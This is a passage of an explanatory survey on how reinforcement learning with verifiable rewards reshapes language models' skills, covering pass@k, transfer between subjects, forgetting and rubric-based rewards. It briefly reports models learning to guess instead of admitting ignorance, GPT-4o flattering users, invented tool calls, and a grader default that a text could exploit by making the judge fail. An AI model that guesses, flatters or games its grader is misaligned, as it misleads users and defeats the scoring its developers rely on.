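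A model's working habits can also suit one setting but not another. Zhu and colleagues found that their trained models' advantage shrank when they allowed fewer turns, and on some tasks it reversed. Given the same positions from ordinary play, the trained model chose the better next action only 46.8% of the time in the programming task and 42.8% in the lake game. During training on the programming task, the reward for finishing rose while the average quality of individual steps declined. The models had become better at repairing mistakes without making fewer of them. That works well when a mistake only uses up a turn, but not when it sends a bank transfer or deletes a database.

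Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident in what it tells its user. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. A model that carries this habit of guessing into medicine or law will make things up, although developers can avoid the problem by penalising wrong answers more heavily than abstentions.

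Reinforcement learning can also shift the profile through a change within the model called entropy collapse. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes how a model concentrates its probability on a few ways of answering early in training and stops exploring alternatives. Whether losing those alternatives is a real loss is part of a larger dispute.

### New ability or better reliability

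Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. Their main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, they sample a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that k answers drawn from the n include at least one of those:

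pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@256 of about 92% on that problem, so a large k reveals abilities that an ordinary test would miss.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did much better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

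RLVR can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256, as an invented example shows. A base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After RLVR, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 16% to 45%, but its pass@256 has dropped from nearly 100% to 50%.

Base models could look better than they are if faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school-mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR had made good solutions more likely to be sampled without adding new ones. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its base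 at every k.

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues and the best-known reply, argues that the training in such comparisons is too short and that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result.

Experiments from 2026 mostly reproduce the original finding for single-answer mathematics. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports it for a 14-billion-parameter model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no change at 256 attempts across five models.

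| Experiment | Success on one attempt | Success on many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 10.3% → 19.8% | 61.6% → 61.4% (256 attempts) |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 19.8% → 28.3% | 68.3% → 66.8% (256 attempts) |
| *What Broke & Why*, Qwen3-14B | Up 2.1 points | 66.7% → 63.3% (64 attempts) |
| Cai and colleagues, standard RLVR | – | Down 0.5 points on average (256 attempts) |
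| Zhai and colleagues, questions needing linked searches | About equal | 77% → 81% (64 attempts) |

The evidence that RLVR shrinks a model's range is weaker than the evidence that RLVR fails to extend it. The losses in the table are small. The figures for Qwen3-14B correspond to 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so its drop may be a single problem.

The number of attempts also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to unfinished base models and treats a rise at 32 attempts as a sign that their range had expanded. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the trained model was more than 8 points ahead at 64 attempts and lost its lead only at 256, so a gain at 32 attempts can't settle whether a model's range has expanded.

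Zhang and colleagues' hybrid of the base and trained models, which took only 4% of its tokens from the trained one, solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, about 6 points more than either model alone. Its lead over the trained model is statistically reliable, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model had evidently learned choices that were useful on problems it could not solve itself, and the lack of variety in its attempts may have hidden their value.

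Other methods can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues located problems at the edge of each model's ability, gave it a teacher model's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran GRPO, repeating the cycle three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points. Because the new solutions came from a teacher, this result supports combining teaching with reinforcement learning, not using RLVR alone.

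*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) changed the reward instead. A small model produced a target behaviour about 0.5% of the time. Training with an all-or-nothing reward failed, but a reward for partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. That is a large practical gain, but the original model could already produce the behaviour. At 0.5% per attempt, it would have done so at least once in 256 attempts about 72% of the time.

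The strongest case for new ability comes from tasks with several steps. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, each question needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. Out of 100 such questions, the trained model solved five that the base model had missed in 64 attempts, and missed one that the base model had solved. This is only suggestive, because if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. In mathematics, which was not part of the training, the trained model gained three problems and lost three, which gives an idea of how much turnover chance can produce.

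Zhu and colleagues provide broader support, because their trained models beat the base models at every number of attempts tested, on four kinds of interactive task. Long tasks might differ because gains in the reliability of each step compound. Suppose a task has 40 steps and RLVR raises the reliability of each from 80% to 95% without teaching the model any new step. Success on the whole task rises from 0.013% to 13%, and pass@256 from about 3% to nearly 100%, so the model can now finish a task that was practically out of its reach.

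*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends a similar view, that RLVR builds new abilities by perfecting their parts. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest a variation on this view, because their models became more reliable by recovering from steps that went wrong, while the individual steps did not improve on average.

The two sides are partly describing different tasks. Better reliability on a short problem is not a new ability, but on a long problem it can amount to one, and the distinction between reliability and ability then stops being useful. All of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and frontier developers can train for far longer, so the limits that Yue and colleagues found may not hold for the largest models.

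Whether RLVR adds new abilities or amplifies existing ones matters less for a model's profile than it might seem. Most users get one answer, so a rise in success rate from 10% to 20% doubles their chance of a correct one, whether or not the ability was there before. But if RLVR mainly amplifies what a base model can already do occasionally, the resulting profile would depend heavily on pretraining. Skills the base model never shows would not improve until a developer supplied examples or partial credit.

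### Two skills and a transfer ratio

A small model with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. It has one trained skill and one untrained skill, both measured in log-odds. The transfer ratio is the untrained skill's gain divided by the trained skill's gain. Suppose the trained skill starts at 1 and gains 2 per round of training, while the untrained skill starts at 0. With a transfer ratio of 0.3, the untrained skill gains 0.6 per round.

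| Round | Trained skill | Untrained skill | Gap in log-odds | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 (73%) | 0.0 (50%) | 1.0 | 23 |
| 1 | 3.0 (95%) | 0.6 (65%) | 2.4 | 31 |
| 2 | 5.0 (99.3%) | 1.2 (77%) | 3.8 | 22 |
| 3 | 7.0 (99.9%) | 1.8 (86%) | 5.2 | 14 |

The gap in log-odds grows in every round. The gap in percentage points grows once and then shrinks, because the trained skill has almost no room left to improve on the test. An evaluator who compared only rounds 1 and 3 in percentage points would conclude that RLVR was making the model's skills more even.

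After n rounds, the gap in log-odds is

starting gap + n × (gain per round) × (1 − transfer ratio)

With a ratio below 1, the gap in log-odds keeps growing. The untrained skill still improves if the ratio is positive, stays the same if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. At a ratio of 1, the log-odds gap stays at 1.0 however long training lasts, but the gap in percentage points falls from 23 to 7 after one round and to 1 after two. With a ratio above 1, the untrained skill catches up. At 1.2, for instance, the log-odds gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.6 to 0.2 over two rounds, and the untrained skill moves ahead in the third.

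All this assumes the trained skill started out stronger. If a developer trains the weaker skill instead, with the same ratio of 0.3, the gap shrinks from 1.0 to zero before the end of the first round, then widens in the other direction. RLVR can therefore narrow the gaps in a profile even when transfer is poor, provided developers use it on weaker skills and stop before the gap reopens.

The steady gain of 2 per round is the least realistic part of the model. At a success rate of 99.3%, about 95% of groups of eight would have identical results and produce no update. The trained skill could keep that pace only if the developer moved on to harder tasks and those tasks still improved performance on the original ones.

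The transfer ratio also depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or log-odds. In the first round, the trained skill gains 22 percentage points and the untrained one 15, a ratio of about 0.66. The percentage-point ratio rises to about 3 in the second round and more than 15 in the third, while the log-odds ratio stays at 0.3. A high transfer ratio in percentage points may mean only that the trained skill was already close to 100%.

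## Testing the effect in controlled comparisons

Since 2025, several groups have isolated the effect of reinforcement learning by giving the same tests to an open base model with and without RLVR. The groups disagree about some skills even when they train the same base model on almost the same problems.

### What the comparison has to control

Each part of the design rules out a different mistake.

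| Part of the test | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| One base model, tested before and after RLVR | Crediting RLVR with a difference in pretraining data |
| Test skills kept out of training | Mistaking practice for transfer |
| A copy given supervised fine-tuning on the same problems | Crediting rewards with an effect that any further training would have |
| Equal reasoning length at test time | Mistaking longer thinking, or answers cut short, for a change in skill |
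| Several training runs with different random seeds | Mistaking luck for an effect |
| A transfer ratio on a stated scale | Comparing gains that are not in the same units |

The supervised control can mislead if its settings are poor. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning cut scores for general skills by 33.2 percentage points on average. But *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) shows that settings with similar gains on the new task can cause very different amounts of forgetting. A low learning rate, which makes each parameter update smaller, caused little. Comparing well-tuned reinforcement learning with badly tuned supervised fine-tuning therefore exaggerates how well reinforcement learning avoids forgetting.

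Seeds matter because chance affects every run, for instance through which answers the model samples. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model trained on school arithmetic, with three seeds for each version of the algorithm. Before this training, the model scored 72.6% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. With one version, the trained models averaged 67.5% with a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so a single run might have shown a slight gain or a loss of more than ten points. With another version, they averaged 72.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.65 points.

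### Mathematics training and 18 tests

The broadest recent comparison is *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems. They used GRPO for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 answers to each problem. They did the same with Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already been tuned to follow instructions. As a control, they fine-tuned a copy of each model on 40,000 correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model.

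The evaluation used four sets of mathematics problems and 14 tests of other skills. These are the average scores for Qwen before and after RLVR, with transfer ratios calculated from them.

| Tests | Before | After | Change in points | Transfer ratio (points) | Transfer ratio (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4) | 28.8 | 40.9 | +12.1 | – | – |
| Coding (3) | 20.6 | 23.4 | +2.8 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
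| Knowledge and planning (5) | 41.2 | 43.9 | +2.7 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| General skills (6) | 44.5 | 48.9 | +4.3 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| General skills without CoQA (5) | 51.1 | 47.9 | −3.2 | −0.26 | −0.22 |

For coding, the ratio in points is 2.8 / 12.1 = 0.23. The last column requires converting each score to log-odds before averaging. On both scales, coding and knowledge rose, but much more slowly than mathematics.

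The result for general skills depends on one test, CoQA, without which scores fell on average. CoQA consists of questions about a passage, and answers are scored by how many words they share with a reference answer. Qwen's score rose from 11.8 to 53.6. Qwen could already solve three quarters of a set of school competition problems, so it could probably already read a passage. Its low initial score more likely came from answers in the wrong form, for example far too long.

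Coding scores rose slowly, but some other scores fell substantially. Qwen's score dropped from 66.2 to 59.6 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and from 35.8 to 29.1 on HaluEval, which tests whether it can recognise made-up content. Its score for using software tools fell from 30.9 to 22.7, and its scores on two tests of refusing harmful requests fell by about 8 points each.

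Gemma changed differently from Qwen after training on the same problems. Its tool use score rose from 43.3 to 52.6, but its planning score fell from 69.3 to 65.0, whereas Qwen's had risen. Its general skills score, excluding CoQA, fell by 2.7 points, slightly less than Qwen's. Yet its transfer ratio for those skills is −1.2, nearly five times as bad as Qwen's, because Gemma gained only 2.2 points in mathematics. Dividing by such a small gain makes the ratio unreliable, so the raw changes are a safer comparison.

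The supervised copies seemed to do far worse outside mathematics. Qwen's IFEval score fell to 22.0, and both models scored zero on HaluEval and on a science test. Qwen had previously scored 42.2 on one of these tests, so its zero suggests unusable answers rather than lost knowledge. The science test allowed only 4,096 tokens, and a model trained to imitate long solutions could have reached the limit before finishing. On the GPQA science questions, where the limit was eight times as high, supervised Qwen's score rose from 42.4 to 56.1, above the RLVR copy's 47.3.

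Qwen's unevenness in sense (a), the spread of raw scores, barely changed. The standard deviation across all 18 tests went from 20.6 to 20.4 points, or from 20.3 to 20.7 without CoQA. Mathematics scores rose a lot, but three of the four had been among Qwen's lowest, so the gains moved them towards the middle. Judging whether Qwen's profile moved further from the human one would require human scores on the same tests.

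### An earlier run that disagrees

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) had already trained the same base model with GRPO on 47,000 problems from the same collection. Their results were much more favourable. Average scores rose from 27.7 to 53.8 in mathematics, from 30.2 to 51.0 on other reasoning tests, and from 45.7 to 53.2 on tests that need little reasoning. (Their table prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.) Calculated from percentage-point gains, the transfer ratios are 0.80 for the other reasoning tests and 0.29 for the tests that need little reasoning.

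Huan and colleagues' Transferability Index divides a model's relative gain on other tests by its relative gain in mathematics. A rise from 10 to 20 counts as a 100% gain, and a rise from 50 to 60 as 20%. The published figures, however, mix relative gains with gains in percentage points. For the RLVR model, the 79.6% reported for other reasoning matches a ratio of percentage-point gains, while the 29.3% for the remaining tests matches the relative formula. That formula would have given 83.9% for other reasoning. The choice of scale matters more for one of the supervised controls, whose loss on the low-reasoning tests is 41% of its mathematics gain when both are measured in relative terms, but 111% when both are measured in percentage points.

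Most of the transfer to other reasoning that Huan and colleagues found came from one planning test, ACPBench, on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Cheng and colleagues measured 54.3 for the same base model and 66.1 after training. The two studies' scores differ by less than one point after training but by about 44 points for the base model, so most of the 55-point gain probably came from how Huan and colleagues prompted or marked the base model. Without ACPBench, the ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.36.

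The two experiments also differ in whether scores fell. In Huan and colleagues' run, IFEval stayed level (69.2 to 70.0) and HaluEval improved (35.7 to 40.7), while in the 2026 run both fell by more than 6 points. The training can't have been identical, because Huan and colleagues' model reached 55.7 on the 2024 AIME and the later one only 33.1. Neither set of scores includes the variation between repeated runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance, and one paper alone isn't enough to settle how the training affects instruction following.

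Both agree that RLVR did less damage than the supervised control. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer the best-known explanation, which is that reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to where it started. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of robot-control models, cites their finding that forgetting tracks the forward KL divergence from the starting model:

KL = Σ p₀ ln(p₀ / p)

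Here p₀ is the original model's probability for each possible output and p is the trained model's. If the original model gives two words equal probability and the trained model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.51. On IFEval prompts, Huan and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 0.019 for their RLVR model and 0.283 for one of the supervised models.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares the two methods on a 3-billion-parameter model and finds that KL divergence does not fully predict what the model forgets. With reinforcement learning, the model kept more of its old skills but learned the new task more slowly. Researchers should therefore compare forgetting at equal gains on the trained skill, because a model that has learned little usually won't have forgotten much.

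### Which subjects help which

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on each of six subjects, using 3,000 examples per subject. The models improved readily at mathematics, code and science after training on other subjects. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and answering questions about tables only when trained directly on those tasks.

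They attribute the difference to pretraining, which covers the first three subjects heavily. If that is right, the benefits of RLVR spread mainly among skills that pretraining already covered well, and other skills fall behind without getting worse. The experiment also suggests a trade-off for developers, because removing easy and faulty problems improved results in the trained subject but harmed transfer to others.

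The way the researchers chose which version of each model to keep probably makes the transfer look better than it was. They tested each model on 13 tasks every ten steps and kept the version with the best average. A version that had improved in its own subject but forgotten others would be less likely to be kept. It would be safer to fix the stopping point in advance or choose it using only the trained subject.

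Later studies also find that transfer depends on which subject is trained and which is tested. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training on one subject improved on the base model's performance in a different subject in nine of twelve pairings. Mathematics training helped widely, but training on other subjects helped mathematics little and database queries least. *GCPO* (2026) reports that tool use dropped sharply after mathematics training with GRPO and its variants, while coding held up or improved. That matches Qwen's result in the 18-test comparison, but not Gemma's.

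Training can also transfer from subjects that look quite unlike the target. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that trained only on puzzles and then solved more hard mathematics problems within a fixed number of attempts. Supervised training on the puzzles contributed to that gain, so it can't be attributed to RLVR alone. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) separates the effects of the two stages, using four seeds. A model learned to produce counterexamples to false mathematical statements, and it improved on other mathematics tests after the reinforcement learning but not after the imitation training that preceded it.

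### Following instructions while doing mathematics

A model that can follow an instruction may still fail to follow it during a long calculation. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a test of 420 mathematics problems with added instructions, such as using no commas or answering entirely in lowercase. A program checks whether the answer follows every instruction, separately from whether the mathematics is right.

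Four Qwen2.5 models trained with GRPO directly from the base model, with no imitation training first, all became more accurate on mathematics benchmarks and worse at following instructions. The clearest case was the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model. Its mathematics score rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of problems on which it followed every instruction fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. Its transfer ratio, the change in instruction following divided by the change in mathematics, is −0.37 measured in percentage points and −0.52 in log-odds.

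The 7-billion-parameter model met every demand on 23 fewer problems. The other three models dropped by only 2, 4 and 8 problems out of 420, and each of those drops could be due to chance. All four models were already poor at the task, so their scores had little room to fall. The supervised copies did as badly or worse, with the 7-billion-parameter one falling to 7.9%, so the loss is not specific to training with rewards.

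Answer length seems to be part of the cause. Fu and colleagues continued training a small reasoning model with different limits on how much it could write:

| Limit during training | Met every demand | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.1% | 36.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4% | 36.3% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 39.8% |

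Doubling the limit from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens brought no gain in mathematics and made the model worse at following instructions. In another experiment, the researchers repeated the instructions at the end of the model's reasoning, just before it answered. Qwen3-32B then followed all of them 59.3% of the time instead of 43.8%, although its mathematics score fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model still had the skill but was failing to apply it after long reasoning. An evaluator who recorded only the 43.8% would have mistaken an attention problem for a missing ability.

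### Guessing, refusing and getting facts wrong

The skill that declined most in these experiments is admitting that a question has no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. They tested the models on 246 problems that people had confirmed to be unanswerable, for instance because a necessary number was missing. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. After training, the four models did so at most 2% of the time. All four had refused more often before training, and some refusal rates fell by more than 80%.

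This is unsurprising because every training problem had an answer and refusing earned no reward. Shi and colleagues confirmed the explanation by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding refusal on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 90% of the unanswerable mathematics problems instead of 2%, and 99% of unanswerable factual questions instead of 9%. However, its scores fell from 90% to 85% on school arithmetic and from 57% to 50% on a harder contest. The change had little effect on the smallest model, which refused only 1% of the unanswerable mathematics problems.

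The 99% figure needs caution because the eight main benchmarks include unanswerable factual questions but no answerable ones. A model that had started to refuse every factual question would have scored just as well. Still, the experiment shows that a small change to the training mix can reverse a severe loss, so the loss came from what the developer rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

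Something similar may happen with tools. In an experiment from *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), training on school arithmetic made a model more likely to invent tool calls when no suitable tool was available, even though the training involved no tools.

Evidence about ordinary factual questions is mixed. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) reviews a comparison of 12 pairs of models. The four models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning all improved on both sets of factual questions, while the three trained with reinforcement learning alone got worse on a trivia test. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites another study that found reinforcement learning often increased hallucinations even after supervised fine-tuning. Neither result isolates the cause, because pairs of released models differ in data and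 rewards as well as training method.

Longer reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause hallucinations. In *HalluWorld* (2026), GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 4.8% of questions about a simulated world both with reasoning off and with it set to high. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at its maximum setting, and from 19.7% to 27.1% on questions about cause and effect. Each comparison uses one model at several settings, so it measures the effect of longer reasoning after training but not the effect of the training itself.

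### Conversation and fiction

Mathematics training can make a model better at conversation. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 competition problems with a checkable reward. On AlpacaEval 2, where another AI judges which reply to an everyday request is better, the model's win rate against a reference model rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. On the harder requests in Arena-Hard, it rose from 26.5% to 64.2%. Training a copy on chat prompts with a learned reward model raised the scores much further, to 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 79.4% on Arena-Hard.

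After mathematics training, the average score on two programming tests rose by 20.7 points, compared with 7.4 for four mathematics tests, which gives a transfer ratio of 2.8 in points and 2.2 in log-odds. If these scores reflect skill accurately, coding was catching up with or overtaking mathematics without being trained. However, some programming scores from before the training may be too low. The study's 8-billion-parameter model scored 32.9% on HumanEval, one of the programming tests, before mathematics training and 87.2% after it, while the 4-billion-parameter model scored 58.5% before training. The larger model was probably not that much worse at programming, and had instead often failed to present its code as the test required.

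Yin and colleagues checked for badly formatted answers in mathematics and found that they made up only 1.8% of the base model's responses. Coding needs the same check. A researcher could also train a third copy of the base model only on the expected answer format, then measure transfer from that copy instead of from the raw one.

The chat-trained copy also serves as a control. It was trained without reference answers, yet it scored 79.2% on a mathematics test, close to the mathematics-trained copy's 79.8%. At this small scale, much of the gain in mathematics evidently did not depend on practising it. Mathematics training did not improve the smaller model's science knowledge, as its GPQA score stayed at 43.4%.

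The conversation scores also depend on the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the usual judge, the mathematics-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell from 29.9% to 8.9%, though the models' ranking barely changed. Any report of a transfer ratio for conversation must therefore state the judge as well as the scale.

There is less evidence on fiction. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) notes that studies of creative writing usually compare a base model with a finished one without separating the training stages in between. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) separates them and measures how much a model's responses to the same prompt differ. For story prompts, the base model's diversity score was 0.540. It fell to 0.276 after supervised fine-tuning, but was 0.543 in a copy that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on mathematics. In this comparison,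 supervised fine-tuning caused the loss, while reinforcement learning on mathematics barely changed diversity in fiction, which it didn't train. The score doesn't measure quality, so the stories could still have become better or worse.

*Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) reports that training with rewards on creative word-association tasks improved story writing in Qwen3 models of three sizes, but the smallest model's vocabulary score on a word-listing exercise fell by half.

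### Losses, standstills and slower gains

An untrained skill has got worse only if its score fell. If its score stayed flat or rose more slowly than the trained skill's, the gap still widened if the trained skill was already ahead, but some of Qwen's mathematics scores had been behind. Changes in this table are in percentage points unless stated otherwise.

| Study and model | Trained skill | Untrained skill | Direction | Size |
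|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues (2026), Qwen3-14B | Mathematics, +12.1 | Coding | Rose more slowly | +2.8 |
| Same | Same | Instruction following | Fell | −6.6 |
| Same | Same | Recognising made-up content | Fell | −6.7 |
| Same | Same | Tool use | Fell | −8.2 |
| Same study, Gemma-3-12B | Mathematics, +2.2 | Tool use | Rose faster | +9.3 |
| Huan and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | Mathematics, +26.2 | Instruction following | Level | +0.8 |
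| Same | Same | Recognising made-up content | Rose more slowly | +5.0 |
| Cheng and colleagues (2025), Qwen2.5 7B and 32B | Each of six subjects | Logic, program output, tables | No meaningful gain | – |
| Fu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, +14.8 | Meeting demands during mathematics | Fell | −5.5 |
| Shi and colleagues, four models | Mathematics | Refusing unanswerable problems | Fell | To 2% or less |
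| Yin and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics, +7.4 | Science questions | Level | 0.0 |
| Same | Same | Coding | Rose faster | +20.7 |
| *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* | Mathematics | Variety in stories | Level | 0.540 to 0.543 |

Scores fell mostly on habits of response, such as following a format, refusing requests, and choosing the right tool. They mostly rose on coding and other step-by-step reasoning skills. This fits the idea that models learn broadly useful ways of reasoning from RLVR but get worse at behaviour the reward doesn't measure. But researchers often choose to test skills where they expect a problem, so counting the table's rows would not show how common losses are.

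### From small open models to frontier training

Like the evidence on pass@k, these results come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most runs lasted a few hundred steps or fewer. The experiments can show that an effect is possible, and sometimes what causes it, but not how large it is in GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

Even modest extrapolation is unreliable for untrained skills. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to Qwen's first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the total computation. The curves predicted mathematics scores well but coding and planning scores much less reliably. A ratio of 0.23 after 200 steps therefore may not hold after 350, let alone in a run a thousand times as large.

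The training mix also differs, which probably makes these results look worse than frontier practice. When the same researchers added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training, its average coding gain rose from 2.8 to 5.5 points. Its instruction-following score still fell, to 56.7, compared with 59.6 after training on mathematics alone. A frontier developer can also include instruction-following tasks, as Shi and colleagues did with unanswerable problems.

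Broader tasks may also transfer better than contest mathematics. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that command-line agents improved at kinds of work they had not trained on, even when they had trained on only two of eight. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), reinforcement learning on application-building tasks left instruction following, mathematics and factual reliability stable or slightly better.

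Longer training could also make matters worse, because it gives a model more time to drift from its starting point, and a developer can protect only the skills that somebody thought to test or include in training. Small open models may also improve unusually easily at first, because some of their early gains come from learning to give a usable answer at all. Frontier models have usually learned this before their long reinforcement learning runs begin.

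A frontier developer could settle much of this by saving copies of one model throughout its RLVR run and testing each one on skills left out of training. Outsiders have to compare finished models such as GPT-4o and o3, which may differ in far more than reinforcement learning.

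## Rewarding skills that are hard to grade

If models improve faster at mathematics and code because a program can check the answers, developers should be able to improve advice, fiction and office work too by finding another way to score them. Developers are already trying this. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, report that Alibaba trained Qwen3 with reinforcement learning in more than 20 domains, using fixed rules to score some answers and a model to judge others. This kind of training does raise scores on hard-to-grade skills, but finding out whether the answers also improve takes more work.

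### Four substitutes for a checker

The preference models used in RLHF reward responses that people tend to like, which are not always good ones. Patel and AJ attribute GPT-4o's tendency to flatter users partly to training on their preferences. In fiction, human judgements are also a weak basis for rewards. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) notes that they are slow and expensive to collect and that readers often disagree.

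A developer can instead give a model judge a reference answer, written by an expert or a stronger model, and have it grade new answers against that reference. This works better for a medical question with one accepted treatment than for a short story, since two good stories may have nothing in common.

A rubric lists criteria for quality, often written for a single prompt, and a judge decides which of them an answer meets. *Writer-R1* (2026) uses rubrics to score open-ended writing, dividing the judge's marks by the maximum possible. If the judge fails to return a usable mark, the text gets 0.4, so a text that deserved less would score higher if it caused the judge to fail. Developers can also combine rubrics with other methods. *LexReward* (2026) uses a taxonomy of legal quality to produce both rubrics and preference data, then uses both to train a reward model for legal work. *From Holistic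 Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

In a simulated workplace, the model does office tasks with records, software and sometimes customers, and a program or a judge scores the result. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates a seller of computer parts, with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. The model handles customer support, and its reward is the share of an expert's criteria that its final response meets.

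### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied rubrics to medicine and science. Their method works like this:

1. A strong model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers.
3. A judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
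4. A formula turns these decisions into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = Σ wc / Σ w

Here c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. The weight w is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. GRPO then compares the 16 rewards in the same way it would compare rewards from a checker. The method is ordinary RLVR when there is only one criterion and a program checks it.

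One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction takes 780 units, but the recommended initial dose is about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. Here are four invented answers, scored on three criteria from the rubric.

| Answer | Uses the formula (1.0) | Recommends about 150 (1.0) | Explains the partial dose (0.7) | Reward | Advantage |
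|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates 780, recommends 150 and explains why | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | +1.37 |
| Recommends 150 and explains why | No | Yes | Yes | 0.63 | +0.35 |
| Calculates 780 and recommends all of it | Yes | No | No | 0.37 | −0.35 |
| Says only that the case is serious | No | No | No | 0.00 | −1.37 |

The second answer's reward is (1.0 + 0.7) / 2.7 = 0.63. The rubric can separate the last three answers, all of which a pass-or-fail checker would fail. But a weighted sum lets a correct calculation offset a dangerous recommendation. The third answer earns 0.37, the same as a safe answer that recommends 150 units without any reasoning.

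Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10, which worked best overall. They tested several kinds of reward on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by doctors. A model trained on the judge's mark without a rubric or reference answer scored 23.9%. Comparing responses with a reference answer gave 31.7%, and using a rubric written without a reference answer gave 32.0%. A rubric based on a reference answer gave 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% from doctors' rubrics.

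### When the same grader trains and tests

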